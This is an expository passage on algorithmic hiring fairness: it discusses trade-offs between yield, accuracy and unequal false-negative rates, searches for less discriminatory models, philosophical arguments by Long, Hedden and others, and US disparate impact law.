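Both models easily beat the recruiters. Li and colleagues conclude that firms need not choose between diversity and quality, and that seems right for a firm that still relies on recruiters like these. But an employer defending a supervised model already has most of the improvement, and switching to the exploring model would lower its yield from 32% to 27%. Over the 2,275 interviews that recruiters held in the test period, that would mean about 614 hires instead of 728, a loss of about 114 people whom the firm would have wanted and who would have accepted.

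The five-point gap may not be real. When Li and colleagues followed the two models over time, they found no statistically significant difference in yield, and by the end the estimates were almost identical. The exploring model's yield stayed fairly stable while the supervised model's seemed to fall, and the researchers saw no evidence that either model learned much in 16 months. There is therefore little reason to think the exploring model gave up yield early to gain information that helped it later. The data are consistent with either no trade-off between the two models or a fairly large one.

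A more serious limitation is that the models predicted whether applicants would be hired, not how well they would perform. Being hired means impressing this firm's interviewers and accepting its offer. Of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, only 296 had performance ratings. Among the workers with performance records, those whom recruiters would have favoured did slightly worse, if anything, and the models' scores were mostly positively correlated with top ratings, some of them statistically significantly. These results don't support the idea that recruiters were sacrificing hiring yield to find better workers, but they can't establish that the exploring model finds better workers either. The figures in the table also aren't false-negative rates.

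Li and colleagues also tested the exploring model without data on race, ethnicity or sex. Its yield fell only slightly, and 14% of the applicants it chose were Black or Hispanic, still a larger share than among the recruiters' choices. They also tested a supervised model with a quota that required its choices to match the racial make-up of the applicant pool. Its yield was about 10%, far below the exploring model's and no better than the recruiters'.

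The quota result is better evidence about rigid quotas in rolling recruitment than about how much accuracy a firm loses by interviewing more minority applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants took only about 13% of the places under the quota. Even if the firm would have hired none of them, the yield among everyone else must have been below 12%, so the quota must also have led the model to choose much worse White and Asian applicants. Li and colleagues blame the quota's rigidity, since the model had to fill each group's share from every batch of 100 applicants, however good or bad that batch was.

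### Equally accurate models that miss different people

An employer may be able to reduce a gap between groups without new information, because the same data can produce many models that are about equally accurate. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. It arises because training involves arbitrary choices, such as which examples to include and which random seed to use (the number that determines the software's random choices). *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) points out that two models can reach the same decisions in different ways, or be equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Only the second kind of difference can change which qualified candidates an employer misses.

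Suppose two models screen 100 people in group B, 40 of whom are qualified.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed candidates | 16 | 8 |
| Unqualified people passed | 4 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False-negative rate | 40% | 20% |
| People passed | 28 | 44 |

Model 2 is just as accurate and misses half as many qualified people, but the employer has to hold 16 more interviews. If it can't, multiplicity helps less than this comparison suggests. When the number of interviews is fixed, equally accurate models miss the same total number of qualified people, so a model that misses one fewer in group B must miss one more in group A. Switching to an equally accurate model can then divide the misses more evenly between the groups, but reducing the total requires a more accurate model.

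How many more qualified people a different model can find with little loss of accuracy depends on how many applicants are close to the threshold. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) studies every model whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible. With 1,000 applicants and a tolerance of one percentage point, an employer can give up ten correct decisions. Passing someone with a 40% chance of being qualified, instead of rejecting them, loses 0.2 correct decisions on average, so the employer could pass 50 such people, of whom about 20 would be qualified. Passing someone with a 10% chance loses 0.8, so the employer could pass only 12 or 13 such people, of whom about one would be qualified.

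Dai and colleagues show that a model chosen at random from within the tolerance will usually be much less fair than the fairest one available. An employer that picks a model for its accuracy alone is therefore unlikely to find the fairest one by luck. They also prove that, with enough data, the average model within the tolerance loses about as much accuracy as the tolerance allows. An employer willing to lose up to a point of accuracy should expect to lose about a point. These results describe what is possible in principle, because the analysis covers every way of assigning decisions to the people in the data, including many that no ordinary training method would produce.

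### How to search for a less discriminatory model

A basic search needs past applicants with known outcomes, divided at random into three sets.

1. Train many models on one set, changing the random seed or resampling the examples each time.
2. Discard any model that is less accurate than the employer can accept.
3. Measure the gap between groups on a second set, and keep the model with the smallest.
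4. Measure that model once on the third set, which has played no part in the choice.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tried this without the accuracy minimum, on American income data and German credit data. They compared the best of 100 models with the average of all 100. They measured utility as the true-positive rate minus a weighted false-positive rate.

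| Data and type of model | Change in pass-rate gap | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes, decision tree | −4.5 points | −1.1 points (not significant) |
| Incomes, logistic regression | −1.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Incomes, random forest, resampled | −1.0 point | +1.2 points |
| Credit, all three types | Not significant | Not significant |

For the random forest, the search reduced the gap and improved utility, so reducing the gap does not always lower utility. For logistic regression, there was a trade-off between the two, and not an especially good one. The credit data had fewer people and hardly any initial gap, and the model that looked best on the second set had the smallest gap on the third set about 1% of the time, the same rate as picking one of the 100 models at random.

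This kind of noise affects false-negative rates even more, because they are calculated only from qualified people. Suppose 100 models each miss 40% of qualified minority applicants, and the second set contains 50 such applicants. If the models' mistakes were independent, the best-scoring model would appear to miss only about 23%. Models trained on similar data tend to miss the same people, so the gap between the apparent and true rates will usually be smaller, but the employer can measure it only by testing the chosen model on applicants who were not used in the search.

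Laufer and colleagues searched for smaller gaps in pass rates, which an employer can measure without outcome data. To search for a smaller gap in missed candidates, an employer also needs outcome data for some of the applicants its old tool rejected.

The same problems affect critics who propose an alternative after the employer has begun using its tool. Laufer and colleagues prove that, if no two applicants are identical, someone can always construct a rule with perfect accuracy on one set of data and no gap in pass rates on another, because the rule only has to memorise the answers. A proposed alternative is therefore convincing only if there is good reason to expect it to work on new applicants, which is more plausible for a simple model than a complicated one.

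### How far to search

An employer could search for a less discriminatory model for ever, since the next one might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives employers a way to decide when to stop. The employer first sets a value on reducing the gap. After training each model, they calculate an upper limit on how much the next one is likely to improve on the best so far. They stop when an improvement of that size would be worth less than the cost of training another model.

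Training more models brings quickly diminishing returns. After n models from the same random process, the next one has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the best so far, or about 1.6% after 60, and any improvement is likely to be small. Hays and colleagues trained about four million models on public data about incomes, employment and mortgages. The gap in pass rates often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average. Training a model cost about $0.00004, so the expense did not justify skipping the search.

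Hays and colleagues drew samples of 3,000 people. Models trained on more data would probably differ less from one another and cost more to train, so employers shouldn't expect the same range from their own tools. The method's most useful lesson is that an employer can exhaust the gains from retraining fairly soon, and then spend its effort on better features or labels. Changing only the random seed can't show that a skills exercise would have found 15 more qualified people in group B.

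Laufer and colleagues prove that different base rates rule out an equally useful tool with equal pass rates only if the current tool is already very accurate. In the two-group example, 60 people in group A and 45 in group B are qualified. A perfect tool would pass exactly those people, so to equalise the pass rates it would have to reject 15 qualified people in group A or pass 15 unqualified people in group B. If utility is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, a perfect tool has a utility of 1 and the best tool with equal pass rates has 0.86. The tool in the example has a utility of only 0.50, so an equally useful tool with equal pass rates is possible, though the proof doesn't show how to build it.

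For missed candidates, the objection fails altogether, because a perfect tool misses nobody in either group.

Even when a search finds a model that misses fewer people without losing accuracy, the model can do worse than expected with real applicants, as Bommasani and colleagues found with the pymetrics models. An employer should therefore ask a vendor for results on the position it is filling.

When two vendors' algorithms predict performance equally well, Parasurama and Ipeirotis advise employers to pick the one whose scores correlate less with the judgements of the hiring managers who assess candidates after the screen. Training an algorithm on managers' own ratings maximizes that correlation. When both algorithms rely on the same résumés, though, an employer may have to give up some predictive accuracy to get scores that differ from the managers' judgements.

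### Changing the weights on several predictors

Personnel psychologists face a similar problem, which they call the diversity–validity trade-off. According to *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), some of the most valid predictors, such as multiple-choice tests of cognitive ability, show large differences between groups, while predictors with smaller differences, such as personality traits, tend to be less valid. An employer that combines several predictors can choose how much weight to give each.

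Suppose an employer combines an ability test with a structured interview, using the same weights for everyone. In this invented example, the test has a validity of 0.3 and a gap of 1 standard deviation between the groups' average scores. The interview has a validity of 0.4 and a gap of 0.3, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.2. With weights w₁ and w₂ on standardised scores,

validity = (0.3w₁ + 0.4w₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 0.4w₁w₂)

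gap = (1.0w₁ + 0.3w₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 0.4w₁w₂)

| Weight on test | Weight on interview | Validity | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Putting 40% of the weight on the test is better than using equal weights here, because it gives higher validity and a smaller gap. To reduce the gap further, the employer has to give up some validity. A weighting is Pareto-optimal if neither validity nor the gap can be improved without making the other worse, and Pareto weighting means finding all such weightings before choosing one.

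Early reductions in the test's weight narrow the gap with little loss of validity. Going from 40% to 20% cuts the gap by about 31% and validity by about 4%. This pattern is general. Validity levels off near its peak, so a small change from the weighting with the highest validity barely lowers it. The gap usually isn't at its lowest there, so a small change in the right direction can reduce it noticeably. An employer that insists on the most accurate weighting may therefore be keeping much of its gap for a difference in validity too small to measure.

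Dropping the test removes another 0.21 standard deviations from the gap but lowers validity by more than twice as much as the previous step. The calculation assumes that the employer knows the validities and gaps. Weights that look ideal for one set of workers will usually do a little worse with the next, so the employer should check them on new people, as it would after retraining a model. Because the gap is between average scores, the employer still has to estimate how many qualified people in each group fall below the threshold.

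### A case where both goals were not met

The same 2023 paper tested oversampling, which gives a model additional training examples, real or synthetic, of minority people who performed well. Oversampling reduced adverse impact slightly but made the models less accurate. Accuracy here meant how well a model reproduced the recorded labels, so if those labels underrated minority performers, the real loss would be smaller. But an employer can't safely assume the labels were biased in that way, because studies often find that ability tests overpredict minority performance.

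Wang and colleagues got better results by adding synthetic answers to their grading model's training data, which barely affected its accuracy. One possible reason is that the original data contained very few top-scoring answers by English learners, so the synthetic ones gave the model new information. When a model already has plenty of examples of good minority performers, giving those examples more weight mainly makes it pass more people like them, including some who aren't qualified.

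## Whether the remaining gap is fair

Suppose the employer in the two-group example has checked its outcome labels, tried better features and searched for other models, and its tool still misses qualified people in one group more often. Everyone scores 0.8 or 0.3, people with the same score are equally likely to be qualified whichever group they are in, and the tool passes only the high scorers. It misses 12 of the 60 qualified people in group A (20%) and 21 of the 45 in group B (47%). Suppose also that nobody knows an affordable way to tell the qualified low scorers from the rest.

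Philosophers have argued about gaps like this mainly since 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether police will rearrest a defendant. Among defendants in a Florida county who avoided rearrest, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Yet a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races. A high COMPAS score harms the defendant, so much of the literature concerns false positives. In hiring, the corresponding error is the false negative, because a high score helps the applicant. Long writes about false positives but says that analogous arguments apply to false negatives.

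### One standard for every applicant

The simplest defence of the gap is that the employer holds everyone to the same standard. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel advise decision makers to estimate each person's prospects as accurately as possible, set a threshold that reflects how bad each kind of error would be, and usually apply it to everybody. They connect this approach to the economist Gary Becker's idea of taste-based discrimination, in which an employer gives up some benefit to avoid a group, whether from prejudice or from ignorance of how good its members are. An employer with accurate estimates and one well-chosen threshold never passes over a better prospect for a worse one, so it doesn't discriminate in this sense.

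To close the gap by lowering group B's threshold, the employer would pass 40 of group B's 70 low scorers and none of group A's 40, although all 110 have the same 30% chance of being qualified. Most of the 40 it passed would be unqualified. They would take up interviewers' time and, if hired, create extra work for their colleagues. If the employer has only 90 interview places, some qualified people in group A would also lose interviews, and the objection to missing qualified candidates applies to them too.

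A later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* adds that formal fairness rules can harm the people they are meant to help. In its college admissions example, several popular rules produce a class that is less diverse and less well prepared than the college could admit under a policy designed for those two goals. This is a good reason not to impose a formula, but it doesn't justify the gap, because a college that aims directly at diversity may well use different thresholds for different groups.

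Corbett-Davies and Goel treat the single threshold as a starting point. They accept that errors may harm some groups more, that places may be limited, and that selecting one person can affect others, as when a diverse student body benefits every student. The defence of a single threshold also depends on good evidence about applicants. They describe a bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. Its scores can be calibrated, and it can apply one threshold to everyone, while still turning down creditworthy minority applicants who live in riskier areas. A single threshold is fair only if the employer has made a reasonable effort to learn about the people it judges.

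*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) suggests comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. In group A the tool makes 12 of each. In group B it makes six false positives and 21 false negatives, so it misses 3.5 qualified people for every unqualified person it passes. An employer that cared less about missing qualified people in group B might produce the same pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Babic and Johnson King (2025) treat such a difference as prima facie evidence that the employer does not care equally about both groups. Hellman says only that it gives reason to suspect unfairness, because the ratio also depends on base rates. That suspicion is unfounded for the threshold here, which is the same for everybody, but the employer may still have made too little effort to find better information on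 group B.

### Filbert's grade

Long argues that unequal error rates give nobody a complaint of unfairness. He imagines a course with two discussion sections and one fallible grader.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| B grades given | 10 | 20 |
| A papers wrongly given a B | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers given a B | 10% | 40% |
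| Share of B grades that are wrong | 20% | 20% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B, so he is the equivalent of a missed candidate. He complains that A students in his section were four times as likely as those in section 1 to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to section 2, because the same paper would have received a B in section 1 too, with the same 20% chance that the grade was wrong. Long argues more generally that unequal error rates give nobody a reason to wish they belonged to the other group. Without such a reason, Long says, nobody has a complaint based on those rates, and if nobody has a complaint, the rates alone don't make the procedure unfair to the group.

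He then changes the numbers so that the grader is harsher with section 1 and gives it 12 Bs, three of them wrong. The error rate for A papers is now 15% in section 1 and still 40% in section 2. Someone who compared only those rates would help the students in section 2, even though the grader is harsher with section 1.

The first step of Long's argument holds only if Filbert would have written the same paper in section 1. The grader marks down good papers four times as often in section 2, so good papers there must look more like B papers. Perhaps the teacher of section 1 explained what graders look for. Filbert would then have a reason to wish he had been in section 1, where he would have been just as able and better at showing it. This version is closer to hiring, because race and class affect the schools people attend, their first jobs and the advice they get about applications. The Stanford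 Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Grant (2023) calls this problem evidentiary unfairness: disadvantaged people tend to lack the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would do well have trouble proving it.

Long could answer that the teaching is at fault, not the grading. That answer excuses a grader who knows nothing about the teaching, but it is a weaker excuse for one who knows that section 2 never learned the conventions and could allow for this by reading every paper more carefully.

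Another of Long's examples shows that equalising error rates doesn't always help the disadvantaged group. Suppose a government used COMPAS scores to give a cash benefit to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising false-positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money. Equalising false-negative rates would not help them either, because the scheme would miss eligible white people more often. COMPAS had rated as lower risk 47.7% of the white defendants whom police later rearrested, and 28.0% of the Black ones. Similarly, if the women applying for a job are better qualified on average than the men, a calibrated tool may miss a larger share of the qualified men, and the equal opportunity criterion would then require a lower threshold for men. Anyone who wants to apply the criterion only where it helps a disadvantaged group needs a reason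 other than the error rates.

### Hedden's coins

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) uses an example without race or sex. Each person is randomly assigned a coin and a room, either A or B. Every coin has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. In hiring, "heads" would correspond to "qualified".

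Room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as the labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Heads people predicted to be tails (false-negative rate) | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
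| Tails people predicted to be heads (false-positive rate) | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| People predicted to be heads who are | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Correct predictions | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The algorithm misses people whose coins land heads four times as often in room B as in room A. Hedden lists 11 statistical criteria that a fair algorithm might have to meet, and this one violates all of them except calibration, even though the base rates are equal. Yet it ignores which room each person is in, uses the only relevant fact about them, and predicts as well as any algorithm could. The error rates differ because room A has more clear-cut cases.

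If this algorithm is fair, then fairness doesn't always require equal false-negative rates. A single counterexample, even an unrealistic one, is enough to prove that. But Hedden accepts that a gap can be some evidence of unfairness and that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. He also thinks a fair algorithm's effects on a disadvantaged group are sometimes a good reason to change or abandon it.

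The example can't show that a particular hiring tool is fair, because no tool has a label containing everything about an applicant. Suppose room B had the same coins as room A, but the labels had worn away, so that the algorithm could only divide the 20 people into ten who averaged 0.6 and ten who averaged 0.4. Every number in the table would be the same, and the scores would still be calibrated. But if someone could have cleaned the labels for a few pence, the people in room B would have a reasonable complaint. Hardt and colleagues prove, similarly, that tests using only groups, predictions and outcomes can't distinguish between some situations that seem to call for different judgements about fairness. An employer therefore has to ask where the gap came from as well as how large it is.

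Coins also differ from people in that a coin has no result until someone flips it, while many applicants can already do the job when they apply. A competent applicant arguably has a claim that the algorithm could overlook, but nobody in Hedden's example has such a claim before the coins are flipped. *People Are Not Coins*, a reply to Hedden, concludes that his argument doesn't apply to most automated decision systems in use today. According to a summary by one of its authors for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, some of the criteria he rejects might be necessary for some of the most widely used systems.

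Hedden tries to extend the argument to real behaviour. He takes any calibrated algorithm and assigns the people it scores to rooms at random. The error rates may differ between the rooms, and injustice may have shaped some people's features, but the algorithm doesn't treat anyone unfairly because of their room. This is correct, but two random rooms of several thousand people would have almost equal error rates. A large gap between large groups must have a cause other than chance, and in hiring that cause may be the kind of injustice that random assignment leaves out.

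Lazar and Stone (2023) make a similar reply in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*. They agree that nothing is unfair in the coin case, because the gap is an innocent statistical artefact, there is no background injustice and nothing is at stake. They think the game would start to seem less fair if people played it repeatedly for real benefits and burdens, and even less fair in an unjust society. An abstract example can leave out the features that make a real case unjust.

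Calibration is the one criterion that survives Hedden's test, but Hu (2025) challenges it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her argument, a score that isn't perfectly accurate can't be calibrated for every group to which people belong. A score of 0.3 might mean the same for Black and white applicants but something different for Black women. Hu therefore rejects the claim that a calibrated score means the same thing whatever a person's group. An employer can partly address this by checking calibration in the groups that matter most socially, as it would for error rates.

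A further problem arises in hiring if men and women with the same qualifications differ slightly in average performance. A score that ignores sex will then be miscalibrated, and the employer could correct it only by marking one sex down. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that we should judge algorithms as we judge discrimination in the job market, where people don't usually regard this kind of miscalibration as unfair. Hedden considers a version of his case in which the coins have no labels and those in one room are more likely to land heads. He is inclined to let the algorithm use the room rather than give up calibration. Few employers would want to defend scoring applicants by sex on those grounds.

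### An equal chance for qualified people

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2019) argue in *Fair Equality of Chances for Prediction-based Decisions* that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects because of a morally arbitrary trait such as race. This principle underlies the case for equal false-negative rates. If being able to do the job is what justifies getting an interview, qualified people in every group should have the same chance of getting one.

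Long thinks the intuition behind equal chances comes from cases where we know who is eligible. Suppose 50 men and 100 women are all known to be eligible for a trip, but there is room for only 120. A fair organiser would hold a lottery that gave each person a one-in-five chance of missing out. An employer can't hold such a lottery because it doesn't know which applicants are qualified. It can equalise the groups' chances only by treating applicants who are equally likely to be qualified differently.

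Qualified candidates can have a claim to an equal chance even if the employer can't identify them. A court can't identify its innocent defendants in advance either, and we would still object if it convicted innocent people of one race more often. But "an equal chance" is ambiguous, as the two-group example shows. If the employer passes 40 of group B's low scorers by lottery, qualified people in each group have an 80% chance of passing on average. However, qualified people with low scores have a 57% chance (40 out of 70) in group B and no chance in group A. The 12 in group A are just as qualified as the 21 in group B, and the employer has the same evidence about all 33.

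So the claim to an equal chance supports closing the gap only if there is a reason to compare groups rather than individuals with the same score. Loi and colleagues argue for comparing groups because race should not affect anyone's prospects. This reason is most convincing where race affected the score itself, as in the version of Filbert's case where only one section had been told what graders look for. It is much less convincing where one group happened to contain more borderline cases, as in Hedden's rooms.

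### Who should pay for the tool's mistakes

The employer chooses the tool and saves money by using it, while applicants have no say, so it seems fair for the employer to bear more of the burden of the tool's errors. Hardt and colleagues made this argument as part of their case for equal opportunity. But it supports only remedies the employer pays for, such as more interviews, a work sample or better data, and does not support taking interviews away from qualified people in group A.

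Lazar and Stone offer a principle that fits this distinction. They argue that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline in its performance for advantaged ones. They apply this to the model's predictions and judge the decisions people make with them separately. If a work sample would identify strong candidates among group B's low scorers and make no difference to group A, an employer that refuses to use it is endorsing an unjust model. Lowering group B's threshold would also find more of the group's qualified people, but the tool would classify 57% of the group correctly, down from 73%, so it is hard to call this a better prediction for group B.

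Lazar and Stone add that the injustice is more serious when the cause is more objectionable and when the organisation has more social power. A large employer therefore has less excuse than a small contractor for using the same flawed tool. Someone still has to decide how large a decline is disproportionate. The principle is also unclear about the most common kind of gap. Lazar and Stone give infra-marginality, where the gap comes from different distributions of scores, as an example of an innocent artefact that makes a gap less unjust. But past discrimination may be why the distributions differ, which would make the artefact less innocent.

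### A gap that past injustice helped to cause

Suppose group B has more low scorers because its members went to worse schools, or because employers kept them out of jobs where they would have gained experience. Hellman objects to decisions based on such evidence. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) summarises her objection before criticising it. She argues that a person compounds an earlier wrong by taking that wrong, or its effects, as a reason to do something that leaves the victim worse off. An employer does this when it rejects people because of the effects of bad schooling, even though it didn't cause the bad schooling.

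This explains why it matters how a gap arose, but it doesn't apply only to missed candidates. Someone whose school was so bad that they never learned the job has at least as strong a complaint as someone who learned it anyway and scored badly. Closing the gap in false-negative rates helps the first person only if they happen to pass by mistake. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* (Castro, O'Brien and Schwan) discusses substantive equality of opportunity, an ideal that covers this person too. It requires that everyone have enough opportunity to develop the qualifications, as well as a fair judgement of them. A low scorer in group A who went to an equally bad school may also have Hellman's complaint.

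Eidelson prefers to focus on the future effects of inequality. He argues that inequality along the lines of race or sex does special harm because it feeds stereotypes, concentrates disadvantage in particular communities and leads to further discrimination. His objection would apply even to an all-knowing employer that picked the people who would do best, if they were disproportionately white and male. Such an employer would miss none of the best candidates, so his argument is a reason to care about who gets the jobs. It could justify hiring more people from group B whatever the false-negative rates were.

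One of the harms he describes does depend on error rates. People who expect employers to reject them have less reason to acquire skills, which can make the employers' low expectations come true. The benefit of becoming qualified is roughly the difference between a qualified and an unqualified person's chance of passing. In group A that is 80% minus 30%, or 50 percentage points. In group B it is 53% minus 11%, or 42 points, so people in group B have slightly less to gain. But if the employer closes the gap by passing 40 of group B's low scorers, 80% of the group's qualified people will pass, as will 62% of its unqualified people, and the benefit will drop to 18 points. On this argument, the employer should look for better information about group B rather than lower its threshold.

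Some evidence may be worse to rely on than other evidence, even when it predicts equally well. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two policing algorithms whose errors both fall mainly on minorities, and proposes a principle of counterfactual independence to show how they differ morally. An employer could apply this principle by asking whether a feature would still predict good work if injustices such as segregation had never happened. A work sample probably would, but a postcode that predicts lateness only because segregation left some people far from the available jobs would not. If the gap comes mainly from features like that postcode, the employer has a reason to replace them even if the screening becomes somewhat less accurate. The reason is weaker than in policing, where mistakes can lead to unnecessary stops and even fatal shootings.

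Hedden would rather correct past injustice through other policies than by changing the algorithm. He compares an algorithm to a congestion charge that weighs heavily on poorer drivers. A city could exempt them, but it would do better to keep the charge and cut their income tax. Similarly, a society could fund better schools and leave the algorithm's scores alone. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, also separates the fairness of a procedure from questions of distributive justice. Hedden's advice is good for a government that can change both policies. An employer can't raise taxes or reform schools, and the applicant it rejects today won't benefit if someone else does so later. Hedden concedes that the better policy is often out of reach, and that changing the algorithm may then be second best.

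### Rejected by every employer

Some features predict well only by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bank whose data happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who all defaulted, so its model marks down anyone with that name. According to the encyclopedia, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that such arbitrariness is a moral problem only when it shuts people out of important opportunities, as it would if every lender used the same model.

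Hiring is moving in that direction. Bommasani and colleagues, who include Creel, report that by May 2023 more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used one vendor, HireVue. When employers share a tool, qualified people are much more likely to be rejected everywhere they apply. If three employers used different tools that were each as inaccurate as the one in the example but made independent mistakes, 0.8% of qualified people in group A and 10% in group B would be rejected by all three. If all three used the tool in the example, those figures would be 20% and 47%.

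An employer can reply that people whom every tool rejects are often unqualified, which Bommasani and colleagues' figures can't rule out. It can also say, correctly, that it controls only its own decisions, but it can ask its vendor who else uses the model and give people the model rejects another way to be considered. Being rejected everywhere is just as bad for a qualified person in group A as for one in group B. This harm adds to the case against the gap because it falls on more of group B's qualified people.

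### "Unintended" and "unavoidable"

The accuracy argument includes the claim that nobody intends the unequal misses. The lack of intent affects how much we blame the employer, but the main defenders of unequal error rates don't rely on it. Hedden prefers to define unfair treatment by its cause rather than by motive, because algorithms probably don't have motives. Becker's definition of discrimination covers employers who are merely ignorant.

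Once an employer has measured the gap, it knows that its tool will keep missing qualified people in group B more often. Moral philosophers have long debated whether people may cause harm that they foresee but don't intend. Under the traditional doctrine of double effect, they sometimes may, if the good they achieve is important enough and they have no less harmful way to achieve it. So even if an employer doesn't intend the harm, it still has to show that the savings from screening are worth the missed candidates and that it has looked for a less harmful method. Its position is also slightly worse than the word "unintended" suggests, because it does intend to reject each low scorer, even though it doesn't intend for any of them to be qualified.

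Calling the gap unavoidable is a weak excuse if it is unavoidable only with the present score or budget, because the employer chose both. The excuse is stronger if the gap would remain even with the best information anyone could reasonably obtain. The employer could still close the gap by filling the same 90 places by lottery, but qualified people in both groups would be worse off. A lottery would miss 55% of them in each group, while the tool misses 20% in group A and 47% in group B. If a lottery is the only alternative, the employer has a good reason to keep the tool.

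Rejecting a qualified applicant is still an error, even when the error is justified. Long accepts that Filbert can complain about his grade, and the applicant can make the same complaint about the rejection. An employer that relies on an imperfect score for its own convenience should at least make it easy for applicants to ask for a second review.

### Does it matter that human recruiters are biased too?

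Employers often defend a tool by saying that the recruiters it replaced were worse. Suppose recruiters missed 30% of qualified people in group A and 60% in group B. The tool misses 20% and 47%, so qualified people in both groups are better off with it, and going back to recruiters would harm the people critics of the gap want to protect. This is a strong argument against abolishing the tool. It doesn't justify the gap if a work sample would reduce the misses further, because the employer isn't limited to those two options.

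The employer also has to show that the comparison is true. In Li and colleagues' study, the conventional model was much better than recruiters at picking people the firm would hire, but it chose Black and Hispanic applicants less than half as often as recruiters did. A tool can therefore improve the average while making things worse for a minority. It can also spread its mistakes across more companies. In the experiment with fictitious applications to large US companies, rejections by different companies looked independent, so someone wrongly rejected by one company still had a fair chance at the next.

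Some people object more to a prejudiced recruiter than to a tool with the same error rates, because the recruiter shows contempt and the tool has no attitudes. That difference matters to someone who faces the recruiter, but a candidate who never learns why they were rejected loses the same interview either way. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's demand for one standard, an employer can fairly use software with this gap if a careful recruiter could fairly use a standardised test with the same gap, and should look for a better tool if the recruiter ought to look for a better test.

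*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, also by Lippert-Rasmussen, describes how organisations sometimes accept that evaluators are biased and limit the effects, for instance by adjusting scores to offset a known bias. An employer can correct a miscalibrated tool in the same way. The score in the two-group example has no such error, so raising group B's scores would need a different justification.

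### When each side would accept the gap

The two sides disagree about fewer cases than their general statements suggest.

| Situation | Defenders of a single standard | Critics of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores understate group B's chances | Correct the scores | Correct the scores |
| An affordable test would find more qualified people in group B | Use the test | Use the test |
| Being missed does more harm to people in group B | Long would allow a lower threshold for group B | Lower the threshold or pay for more interviews |
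| No better evidence exists, and the groups' scores differ for innocent reasons | Accept the gap | Lazar and Stone could accept it; Loi and colleagues' principle counts against it |
| No better evidence exists, and past injustice explains the difference | Accept the gap and correct the injustice elsewhere | Hellman and Eidelson both see a reason to act, though not specifically to equalise false-negative rates |

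Even in the last case, an employer that can conduct 40 more interviews can reduce the gap without treating equal scores differently, by holding a lottery among all 110 low scorers. On average, this would find 12 more qualified people, about eight in group B and four in group A. The false-negative rates would fall to 30% in group B and 13% in group A, shrinking the gap from 27 percentage points to 17. Giving all 40 interviews to group B would also find 12 qualified people and would close the gap completely. The remaining disagreement is about whether closing it completely justifies passing over four qualified people in group A for four in group B with the same scores.

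## When the law accepts the accuracy argument

No American statute requires an employer to know what share of qualified applicants its screening rejects. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal ban on job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, lets rejected applicants challenge a neutral practice that disadvantages one group. An employer can win such a case by showing that the practice predicts good work, but it can still lose if a comparable tool would produce a smaller disparity.

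The Supreme Court established this doctrine, disparate impact, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Courts take three questions in order:

1. Does a particular practice cause a disparity between groups? The applicant has to prove that it does.
2. Is the practice "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity"? The employer has to prove that it is.
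3. Is there an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparity, and does the employer refuse to adopt it? The applicant has to prove both.

Lack of intent is not a defence. In *Griggs*, the company lost even though the lower courts had found that it did not mean to discriminate.

### Is there a disparity?

Courts usually answer the first question by comparing pass rates, with an impact ratio, a significance test or both. In the two-group example, the tool passes 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. The ratio is 0.5 and the z-score is 4.3, so group B's applicants would have little trouble showing a disparity at this stage. The tool's 74.5% accuracy doesn't affect the answer.

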